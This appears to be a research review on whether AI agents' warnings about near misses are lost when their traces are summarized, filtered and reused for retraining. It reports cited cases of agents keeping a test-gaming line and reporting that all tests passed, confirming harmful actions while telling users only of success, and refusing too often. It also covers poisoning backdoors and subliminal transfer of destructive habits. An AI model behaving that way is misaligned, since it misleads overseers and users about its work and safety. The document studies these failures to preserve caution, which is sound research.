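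Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Llama 3.3, however, more often made radiology sentences less certain. Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve certainty when paraphrasing the scientific sentences. The shifts up and down then roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed from the original in certainty. Telling a model to keep doubts in a summary would therefore probably help less than hoped.

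Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied much longer chains. A model received a text and passed on "the important parts" to a fresh copy of the same model, which did the same, and so on 100 times. One text was an invented news story about a plan to renovate public libraries, in which a councilman voted against the plan because the timeline was unrealistic and the budget was likely to grow. On average, about nine of the 26 tracked details survived. The city's name always did, but claims and hedges, including the councilman's reasons for objecting, typically disappeared within a step or so.

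A second text set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, on average less than one of the three was still recognizable. The share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%.

An agent is unlikely to compact its history 100 times, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. At the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tried, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. The comparison is loose because each compaction also adds new material, but an ordinary long run could be long enough for this kind of loss.

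Dissent can also disappear in a single step when a model summarizes many people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they considered their own view a minority one. Every model compared represented these self-described minority views less well than the rest. This evidence is about public opinion, but a similar problem arises if one agent in a group objects and a model condenses all the agents' messages into one report.

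A developer who checks summaries with an automated similarity score may not notice that objections are missing. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that systems can suppress minority views even when their summaries are similar in meaning to the source. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story, the final texts had lost two-thirds of the details but still scored about 0.78 for similarity to the original.

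### When retelling makes a warning stronger

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass messages about risks along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, but the sense of risk was preserved better than the facts, because people reshaped the messages to fit what they already believed. The sense of risk could even grow as the messages were retold.

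In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found a related bias in ChatGPT. When asked to summarize and retell stories from earlier experiments with people, it favoured negative and threat-related content, as people do. That model is now several generations old, and *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) suggests that such results may not transfer easily, since small biases accumulated differently depending on the starting text, the instructions and the model.

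Differences in instructions may explain much of the conflict between these results and the compaction studies. People retelling a story pass on what seems worth knowing, which usually includes threats. A model compacts a history so that it can finish a task, and a danger that has passed no longer affects that task. If one agent passed an incident report about the settings file to another as news, the warning might therefore survive or even become stronger. The same warning would be more likely to drop out if it were one sentence in the history of a three-hour migration. No experiment seems to have compared instructions to retell and to compact using the same warning.

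The strength of an argument also affects how much of it survives when it is passed on with others. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The argument from physical safety kept 28% of its content when relayed alone and 29% when relayed with three others. The argument that the event might harm the university's reputation kept 38% alone but only 15% with the others. An agent's warning that a script will delete customer records resembles the safety argument. A warning that nobody has confirmed the database address is more procedural and might be lost, although it could be the more useful of the two.

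Writing a warning more forcefully would probably not protect it. In the same study, the most assertive texts lost an average of 2.27 points on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, while the most hedged ones gained 1.70. Highly emotional posts also lost more than three points of emotion on a seven-point scale, compared with less than one for a moderately emotional post. Those posts announced a change of career, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens to alarm.

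If models tend to make statements more certain, they could exaggerate possible hazards and erase doubts about apparent successes. For example, "This script might delete customer records" can become "this script deletes customer records". "All checks passed, but I could not confirm which database they ran against" can become "all checks passed", which omits the warning.

A stronger warning is not necessarily a better one. Moussaid and colleagues found that content faded while the sense of risk grew. If agents' summaries changed in that way, the report about one wrong settings file could become a general statement that migrations are dangerous. A successor trained on many such statements might stop to ask before every migration. That would be a form of *over-warning*, or raising warnings, refusals or questions where none is needed.

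## What a model retains from a small number of warning records

A warning that gets through sampling, filtering and summarizing still has to change the model. Twenty warnings among 10,000 traces might teach a successor a great deal or almost nothing. Experiments on rare training material seem to disagree about how much models learn from it. In some, models barely learned facts that made up too small a share of the data, while in others a fixed number of examples taught a behaviour however much other data surrounded them. No study seems to have used agents' warnings, so it matters whether a warning is more like those facts or those behaviours.

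### Facts and their share of the data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave five details, such as a birth date and an employer, in varied wording. The smallest model in their main tests of how the biographies' share of the data affected recall had 70 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With 320,000 biographies, this model recalled almost nothing when they made up less than about 30% of the data. Above that share, accuracy climbed. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

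Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model lowers its average error most by storing whatever improves its predictions most often, so a rare detail is not worth the space. Longer training repeats the web text as well as the detail, so the detail is no more worth storing than before. The outcome depends on each fact's share of the training data, which at the 30% mark was about one token in a million per biography. Discarding some biographies can therefore help the model learn the rest. A larger model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, but training on a random half of them raised its accuracy to 37%.

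The threshold also depends on the size of the model. In their experiments it followed

threshold share ∝ 1 / (number of parameters)^1.15,

so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. The largest model they trained had 6.9 billion parameters, and applying the formula to much larger commercial models would be a guess.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also found that what a model remembers depends on its share of the training text. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training text, up to 256 copies of each. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens generally remembered less than a model of the same size trained on 100 billion. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. If a company keeps training one model on new logs, an incident that appears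 only in the early logs could fade in the same way, even if nobody deletes its record.

### Behaviour and the number of examples

The contrary result comes from research on sabotage, in which somebody plants documents in the training data to make a model behave oddly whenever a particular cue appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to produce the behavior at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

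Model size accounts for part of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model. When both grow tenfold, a fixed number of documents falls to a tenth of its former share of the text, but the threshold in the formula above falls to about a fourteenth of its former value, so the share could stay above the threshold. This cannot be the full explanation, because they also trained some models of the same size on half or double the usual amount of text, and it made little difference, whereas five times as much text clearly weakened memory in the *Hubble* models.

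The remaining difference is probably due to what the model had to learn. The 320,000 biographies contained 1.6 million separate details, and knowing one person's employer does not help predict another's. The planted documents all demonstrated a single rule, tied to a cue that ordinary text did not contain.

Suppose a training set contains 200 warnings about 200 different incidents. Each incident, such as the settings file that mislabels the live database, appears only once, like a detail in a biography. But the set has 200 examples of an agent noticing a problem and reporting it, and that habit is more like a triggered behaviour.

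However, the habit is harder to learn than a response to a fixed cue. An agent may have to recognise that a settings file contradicts an error message, and the next near miss may involve neither. Gu and colleagues found thresholds for learning facts and also for learning a skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. So a few hundred warnings may not always be enough, and the number needed presumably grows with the difficulty of recognising when a warning is due.

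Refusals are a closer comparison, since a model also has to recognise many differently worded requests as harmful. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), earlier work found that if about 5% of fine-tuning examples are refusals of harmful requests, the model often responds safely to about 95% of such requests. That 5% is 25 times the share of warnings in a set with 20 per 10,000, though a smaller share of refusals might also work.

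Which examples a developer keeps may matter as much as how many. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that a small set of safety examples, chosen to cover different kinds of behaviour and harm, worked better than simply adding more. Repeating one example mostly teaches a model that example. When Wei and colleagues inserted test questions repeatedly, models got better at those questions but, with small exceptions, no better at unseen questions from the same test. Reports of fifty different faults would therefore probably do more to strengthen a successor's tendency to warn than fifty reports of the settings file, which would help it remember that file.

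### Whether similar situations get the same response

In the documents that Souly and colleagues planted, the same kind of text always followed the cue. Agents' traces are less consistent, because some agents that notice a wrong address report it while others say nothing.

Suppose 25 of 10,000 traces involve a mislabelled database, and the agent warns in 20 of them. If the developer adds 90,000 traces in which all the settings are correct, the share of traces with warnings drops from 0.2% to 0.02%, but agents still warn in 80% of the mislabelled cases. If the developer instead adds 175 traces in which the database is mislabelled and the agent continues without warning, the overall share hardly changes, but the warning rate in mislabelled cases falls from 80% to 10%. A successor that can recognise a mislabelled database should therefore warn about it much less often after training with the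 175 added traces than with the 90,000.

Silence can be easier for a model to learn when it follows a pattern. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) argues that a model can absorb errors more easily when it can predict them from the problem. If agents fail to warn at random, the warnings may still stand out as the response that fits the facts. If they stay silent whenever a retry succeeds, the successor has a simple rule to learn, and that rule would cover the migration in the invented case.

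Routine traces can even help a model learn when to warn. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on requests from a user called Michael, answered with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book. When Michael then asked about other subjects, the model answered in a 19th-century manner at most about a tenth of the time. When they added many similar requests from other users, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 72% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. Adding general instruction data did not have this effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, without the contrasting examples, the training data did not show whether the old-fashioned answers went with the task or with the name.

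By analogy, a model trained only on migrations that ended in warnings might associate warnings with migrations in general. Adding uneventful migrations, in which the address was correct, would let it learn that the warning goes with a wrong address. The commission on the *Challenger* accident needed the flights without ring damage for a similar reason. A developer who wants to preserve warnings therefore has reason to keep some closely matched routine traces with them.

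### When there is only one example

Many near misses will have no close match in the data. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) explains why a learner may do best to memorize such cases. By Feldman's informal definition, a learner has memorized an example's label if it gets the label right after training on that example but probably would not have otherwise. Memorizing can help because real data often have a long tail of rare types, and for some of them the learner has only one example, too few to show a general pattern.

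Suppose 100 kinds of fault each appear once in a training set, and 40 of them will occur again, but nothing in the data shows which 40. A model that memorizes all 100 will be prepared for those 40, though it will waste some capacity on the other 60. If it instead treats every fault that appears only once as noise, it will be unprepared when the 40 recur. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

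A false alarm, like a real warning, may occur only once. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, a learner cannot statistically distinguish mislabelled examples from useful examples of rare groups during training. A model that memorizes one-off warnings will therefore also memorize mistaken ones. Feldman's theory concerns classification, and according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. The theory explains why memorizing rare examples is worthwhile but does not show that a model will do so. Gu and colleagues found that a model with limited capacity may skip them.

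### Habits that later training leaves alone

A successor begins each round with what it retains from earlier training, which may include a disposition to warn. New training can destroy some or all of that disposition. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training *catastrophic forgetting*, and several groups have found that it depends on who wrote the training examples.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how much their performance fell on others, including two safety tests. They compared training a model to imitate a larger model's correct answers with reinforcement learning, which uses *on-policy* data, or data that the model being trained has just produced. The table shows results in percentage points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

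| Task used for training | Imitation: gain on task | Imitation: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on task | Reinforcement learning: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Training a model on its own outputs does not prevent forgetting if those outputs are out of date. Chen and colleagues found that forgetting was still severe when they collected correct answers from the original model once and trained on that fixed set, but mild or absent when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A company that gathers months of traces and then trains on them for several passes is closer to the fixed set. Cursor's five-hour loop is closer to the refreshed one. Each of its batches may lack a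 rare near miss, but the loop may also do less damage to habits that the training isn't meant to change.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that a model forgets more the further its probabilities on the new task move from their original values, as measured by KL divergence. They suggest that on-policy training causes less forgetting because it reweights answers the model already gives, and so tends to find a solution close to the starting point. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data helps, but the link with KL divergence did not always hold in their experiments.

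Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a result about rejection sampling that shows the limits of this protection. If a filter keeps only successful outputs, the filtered distribution is the closest one to the original, in KL divergence, in which every output succeeds. Suppose that in a near miss, an agent escalates 30% of the time, finishes the job and reports the problem 30% of the time, and finishes silently 40% of the time. If only finished jobs pass, the closest successful distribution is 43% reports, 57% silence and no escalations. The ratio of reports to silence stays the same, but escalation disappears even under the smallest change that makes every output succeed. On-policy training can thus preserve habits that don't affect the reward, but not those that fail the grader. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites a related 2025 finding that reinforcement learning can favour paths a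 model is already likely to take and suppress rare but useful ones.

Later attempts to get the same benefit without a reward have had mixed results. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used a model that had been shown a demonstration to teach the same model without the demonstration, and this caused substantially less forgetting than ordinary imitation. But in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with another form of self-distillation forgot more than those trained with standard reinforcement learning and sometimes collapsed, as teacher and student amplified each other's quirks. They conclude that on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting.

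None of these groups tested warnings, and general safety scores can remain stable while a narrower behaviour weakens. Even a thoroughly learned behaviour can fade. After Souly and colleagues stopped training one model on the planted examples, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened its response to the cue.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Dispositions can also pass to a successor model through traces that never display them, as Engels and Nanda's filtering experiment suggested. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes acquired the teacher's liking for cats, although the data never mentioned them.

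The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that identical starting weights are required, because the student needs the same internal structures to connect the unusual number patterns with the trait. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction.

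Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. They trained tens of thousands of small students on number sequences and counted those that favoured the animal more than every untreated student did. With the same base model, 97% did, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, with a typical increase among them of 0.8 points. They also obtained the effect when updating all of a model's weights, so it is not limited to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

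The most relevant experiment on agents is in Dang, Xie and Younis's *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). They trained a teacher model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account, over reversible ones. They then had it produce traces for harmless tasks and discarded every trace that mentioned deletion or anything similar. A student trained on the remaining traces chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model and 6.9% for a student whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. The first student's rate ranged from 9% to 60% across three training runs.

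Caution might also pass through clean traces if carelessness can. The cautious teacher's student chose reversible actions in 83% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1% for the original model. But the filter had left reversible actions in the student's training data, so the student may have just copied them. Reversible actions were also the wrong choice in those tasks, which suggests that a successor could inherit caution without the judgement about when to use it.

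Dang and colleagues also tested a teacher that had learned to be destructive mainly when a certain phrase was present. It did not pass on this condition to its students at all, though they caution that the teacher had learned the behaviour weakly. This result is discouraging for warnings, which are also conditional, since an agent should speak up only when something is wrong. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer a response to a trigger, as well as a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, but that the effect is sensitive to the precise setup. Unrelated traces are therefore an unreliable way to preserve warnings.

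### Consequences for the three kinds of loss

Knowledge of a particular incident is the most easily lost. A single sentence about one settings file makes up a tiny share of the data and doesn't help the model predict anything else, and the model's knowledge of it fades with training on later logs that omit it. Larger models are more likely to retain it, as are models trained on another description of the incident in different words.

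A falling share of warning records harms that knowledge, but it does not necessarily weaken the habit of warning, which probably depends more on how consistently agents respond to near misses. That consistency also affects the test of the central hypothesis, because agents probably use an unusual database command in much the same way whenever a task needs it, whereas they respond to near misses in conflicting ways. Even if warnings and the command kept equal shares of the data, the successor model could lose the habit of warning sooner than the ability to use the command.

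That disposition could also remain after the records are gone, because a modest number of consistent and varied examples may be enough to sustain it and on-policy training may not change it. A developer who deletes every warning and tests the next model might therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that the warnings were unnecessary. The loss could appear several rounds later, or when the developer trains a new base model on the old traces. The new model would have to learn when to warn from those traces, which would no longer contain any warnings.

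## Whether agents become less cautious after learning from their own work

A successor that warns less often leaves fewer warnings in its own traces, and the next model learns from those traces. Suppose agents report 60% of near misses, and each round of training leaves the successor with nine-tenths of the reporting rate in its data. If every successor learned from the original traces, the rate would be 54% no matter how many rounds the developer ran. If each one learns from its predecessor's traces, the rate after five rounds is

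0.60 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 35%.

Training only on successful runs could cause such a shortfall, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for agents. But repeated retraining would compound a shortfall from any cause. For example, practice at finishing tasks might make an agent less inclined to stop. If warnings instead increased, retraining would compound that too, and agents would warn more each round.

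The share of traces containing a warning can stay the same as agents become less cautious, because careless agents have more near misses. In the earlier filtering example, agents reported 60% of near misses, and 2% of traces contained a warning. If near misses rise from one trace in 30 to one in 20 and reporting falls to 40%, the share is still 2%. But agents now leave 60% of near misses unreported, up from 40%, and the next model learns from those examples too.

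No experiment seems to have followed this whole loop. The closest ones test whether an agent becomes less cautious after learning from its own work, and they mostly measure caution by whether the agent refuses harmful requests.

### When self-training changes the weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested three self-training methods that update a model's weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and earns a reward when running the code confirms its answer. AgentGen has a model generate simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on runs of those tasks. SEAgent, which operates a computer, trains on increasingly difficult tasks, with emphasis on the steps that caused its earlier failures.

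The researchers gave the models harmful requests before and after training. All the Absolute-Zero and AgentGen models were less safe afterwards. To track the change, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and repeated HarmBench, a test with 400 harmful requests, every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards during training.

The SEAgent result is more relevant to warnings because some of the hazards were in the environment, not in the user's request. Before self-training, the agent avoided clicking on phishing websites and refused harmful or biased instructions. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the phishing sites. An agent that doesn't avoid these sites is also unlikely to report them.

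Ordinary forgetting is a more likely cause of the steady decline in Absolute-Zero than the feedback loop, although the decline looks like what the loop would produce. The model trained on coding problems, which presumably gave it nothing to refuse, so the data would have contained no refusals from the start, and the decline can't have come from their gradual disappearance. Forgetting might have happened just as quickly with a fixed set of coding problems.

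The starting models also limit what we can conclude from the result. One of the two was a base model, which hadn't yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it had little deliberate caution to lose. That can't explain every decline, since AgentGen started from a Llama model that had already had this training.

Some evidence points the opposite way. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check grades each answer, improved reasoning without degrading safety. Chen, Razin and colleagues likewise found little forgetting after reinforcement learning, in tests that included two for safety. Absolute-Zero also uses automatically checked rewards, so this kind of reward does not by itself determine whether caution survives. The difference might come from the starting models or from letting the model invent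 its own tasks, but no experiment seems to have isolated the effect of either. Developers can also make models more cautious by rewarding caution directly, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did at OpenAI.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage by giving one Absolute-Zero model a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, or 13 more of the 400 requests, but remained below its original level.

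### When only the memory changes

Many agents learn without retraining. Their software saves lessons from past runs and puts the relevant ones into the model's context when a new task arrives. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds of fixing real software bugs, the agent collected strategies that had worked. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 54.4% of the requests when the strategies were in its context, compared with 99.4% when they were not.

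The agent produced harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded. The fall in refusals is more relevant to the loss of warnings, because it shows how much less often the agent was willing to stop. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%.

Deleting the memory should restore the agent's original behaviour, since its weights never changed. This wouldn't undo the effects of retraining, which are in the weights. The two kinds of learning can also combine, because an agent with a misleading memory produces traces. If its developer trains a successor on them, a temporary loss of caution could become part of the successor's weights.

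A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. In another test, the researchers wrote a medical agent's past experiences by hand and put them in its context. The agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing when it should have escalated. This is one of the few examples in the study that directly concern a missing warning.

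### Seven models that learned only from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience is enough to make agents less cautious. They gave seven models a memory of reusable procedures taken entirely from harmless tasks, without changing the models' weights. They then asked the models to do harmful things in a web browser, with other web tools and in a simulated household. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each model carried out without the memory and then with it.

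| Model | Browser | Other web tasks | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
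| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 differences are increases, though some are small enough to be due to chance. The average increase was about 12 percentage points in the browser tasks, 3 in the other web tasks and 8 in the household tasks.

A longer context can itself make models behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control with five of the models and a second memory system, which adds notes as the agent works. They removed the notes and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. In the browser, the models carried out an average of 41.2% of harmful tasks with no notes, 53.4% with notes and 42.6% with the longer instructions. In the household, the figures were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. The content of the notes evidently mattered more than their length. The longer instructions included extra clarifications and constraints that may have made the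 models slightly more careful, but the models also did worse with notes than with nothing added.

The researchers attribute this to the notes from harmless tasks, which describe how to get things done but not when to hold back. Three annotators examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In the household tests, though, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Those agents had previously failed to carry out the harmful task because their output was malformed. They had become more competent, not less cautious, so the rise in completed harmful tasks overstates the loss of caution.

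When the agents added notes as they worked, the harm rose early and then mostly levelled off. In one run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B went from about 52% to just over 55% and never recovered. In the opening example, by contrast, each round removed the same proportion. One possible reason for the difference is that the agent read only three notes at a time, however many it had stored, whereas training on a growing collection of traces has no such limit. GPT-4o behaved less safely when it read more notes at a time.

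### What happened when the memory contained refusals

In the experiment most relevant to keeping warnings, Zhao and colleagues had four models learn from harmless tasks mixed with 50 harmful ones. The notes kept in memory from the harmful tasks recorded only refusals in one condition, only tasks the agent had carried out in another, and both in a third.

The published curves for GPT-4o show that harm kept rising when the agent had notes on completed harmful tasks. Refusal notes prevented most of the rise, even alongside notes on completed harmful tasks. However, the agent then succeeded at noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. So records of caution can sustain caution, at least when kept in an agent's memory, but they can also cause over-warning.

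It is uncertain whether this would carry over to training. A memory system searches for notes that resemble the current task, so it can find even a single refusal note when a similar request arrives. Training has no such search, and a rare example has to influence the weights alongside all the other examples. The refusal notes were also not rare. If the web experiment used the same 106 harmless tasks as the team's other tests of this memory system, harmful tasks made up about a third of the agent's experience. Warnings probably make up a far smaller share of a company's logs.

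### Newer evidence and what refusals leave out

Later experiments support the finding that agents can become less safe by learning from their own work, although the two described below changed the agent's software, not its weights. In *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), personal-assistant agents rewrote their instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks. In the main results, the changed agents failed 43.9% of safety tests and the unchanged ones failed none. This gap is partly due to the method, because an automated search looked for cases in which only the changed agent failed. Across all the candidate tests the search tried, the changed agents failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. In 242 cases, only the unchanged agent failed.

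Das and colleagues also came closer to measuring warnings themselves than the other studies did. They had a model label 480 reasoning traces from the agent Kimi K2.5 without showing it the outcomes. The unchanged agent identified an unsupported claim in 24.6% of its traces, and the changed agent did so in 11.2%. The share of traces in which the agent kept to a safety boundary fell from 40% to 25%. If a successor were trained on the changed agent's reasoning, its training data would contain fewer remarks that could lead to an objection, such as "nothing in the records confirms this." But these traces also came from the search for failures, so the drop in ordinary use could be much smaller.

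In Mao, Zhao and colleagues' *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents saved procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in later, harmless tasks. Half of the tasks that the agents learned from were malicious, so this is not evidence about agents that learn only from harmless work. Lessons kept in files can be checked, and when the researchers added a step that checked each skill before the agent saved or reused it, harm in the later tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

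This research uses refusals as an imperfect substitute for warnings. An agent refuses because of what the user asked, but it reports a near miss because of something it found or did. In the migration case, the request was harmless, so the agent had nothing to refuse. A model could stop refusing requests for malicious code and still mention a mislabelled database, or the reverse. Refusing and warning both interrupt a task, so they might become rarer together, but nobody seems to have measured this.

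These studies also don't compare caution with other rare behaviour, so the decline in refusals could be part of general forgetting. The experiments make a loss of caution plausible, particularly when an agent learns only from completed tasks, but they don't show how that loss compares with the successor's other losses.

### Warnings that agents never write

Some warnings are missing from the logs for reasons that have nothing to do with retraining. An agent has to notice a problem and then raise it, so

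disposition to warn = chance of noticing × chance of raising what it noticed.

If an agent notices 80% of near misses and reports three-quarters of those, it reports 60% overall. That rate falls to 40% if the agent still notices 80% but reports only half of them. It also falls to about 40% if the agent notices 53% and reports three-quarters of them. The logs would look much the same in both cases, but a developer would have to improve reporting in the first and detection in the second.

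In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) placed 18 models in small teams where a scripted teammate caused a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. In 45% of the 5,094 failed runs, the model had recognised the problem before it failed. Among the leading models, the figure was 62%.

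The researchers judged recognition from the models' messages, so in those runs the model had usually put its doubt in writing before abandoning it or failing to follow through. In negotiations over how to divide resources, models pushed back at least once in 86% of the 965 runs in which they eventually gave in. The benchmark counts these runs as failures, but a grader that checked only whether the team reached an agreement would pass them. A successor trained on such runs could learn to object and then give in under pressure, and counting objections would not reveal this.

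Other failures happened because the model did not notice that action was needed. In a closer study of six models, Wu and colleagues looked at tasks where the team needed something that no one had been assigned to do. The model missed the need in 88 of 91 failures, and when it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three leading models also took the initiative less often when they were busy, in 72% of runs on a busy simulated workday compared with 92% on a quiet one. A model can therefore produce fewer warnings because it has more to do, even if its weights have not changed.

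The study also contains evidence against a general loss of caution. The leading models passed at least 93% of tests on refusing unsafe pressure and nearly all of those on reporting misconduct, even though developers increasingly train models on earlier models' work. Separate safety training probably explains much of these results. The models did worse with problems they inherited. In one task, an earlier model had added a line that deliberately returned a wrong answer so that a faulty test would pass. Claude Opus 5.5 took over, wrote that the test had a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

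A doubt may also appear only in an agent's private reasoning. *SEAM* (2026) describes computer-use agents that recognised a harmful action and confirmed it anyway. One agent wrote that it saw a potential safety issue, confirmed the action and told the user only that it had succeeded. A developer who stored only the agent's messages, and not its reasoning, would lose that doubt and keep a record of an uneventful success. At the moment of confirming, agents said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the relevant fact was on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it several screens earlier.

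Agents can work around a problem without treating it as one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of faulty tools, found that reasoning models changed their next action more often than the ordinary versions of the same models, but they treated fewer results as problems and recovered no more often. The agent in the migration case might correct the database address and carry on, leaving a trace that contains a useful correction but no report of the problem.

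Working in a team can also suppress warnings. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the task of building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch nearly all cases, but the task's cost limit made this impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 5 points or less.

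The team members used the same model as the single agent, so retraining played no part. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Together, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across models. The link was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, and the analysis cannot prove that the behaviour caused the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models.

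In one version of the sepsis task, programmers had to report any safety concern they encountered to the project manager. This did not reliably solve the problem, because an agent that never runs the whole program has no concern to report. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

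A company that moved from single agents to teams between two rounds could therefore find fewer warnings in its logs even if the new model were as inclined to warn as the old one. If it then trained the next model on those logs, the change in how it organised its agents could make that model less inclined to warn.

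## Which weighting rules could preserve warnings, and what they cost

A developer that knows how often its filter removes warnings can partly compensate by *weighting*, or making some examples count more in training. It can repeat those examples, sample them more often, or scale up their contribution to the loss, the error score that training reduces. Nobody seems to have tested a weighting rule on agents' warnings, so the evidence comes from other rare content, such as unusual proofs, small languages and minority image classes.

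### Correcting for what the filter removed

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives each surviving record a weight proportional to one divided by its chance of surviving. A record that survives half as often as others gets a weight of two. In the earlier example, 40% of traces with warnings passed the filter, compared with 80% of the rest, which left 80 traces with a warning and 7,840 without. With a weight of two, the 80 count as 160, and

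160 / (160 + 7,840) = 2%,

which was the share before filtering. The same weight returns the reporting rate in near misses from 43% to the original 60%.

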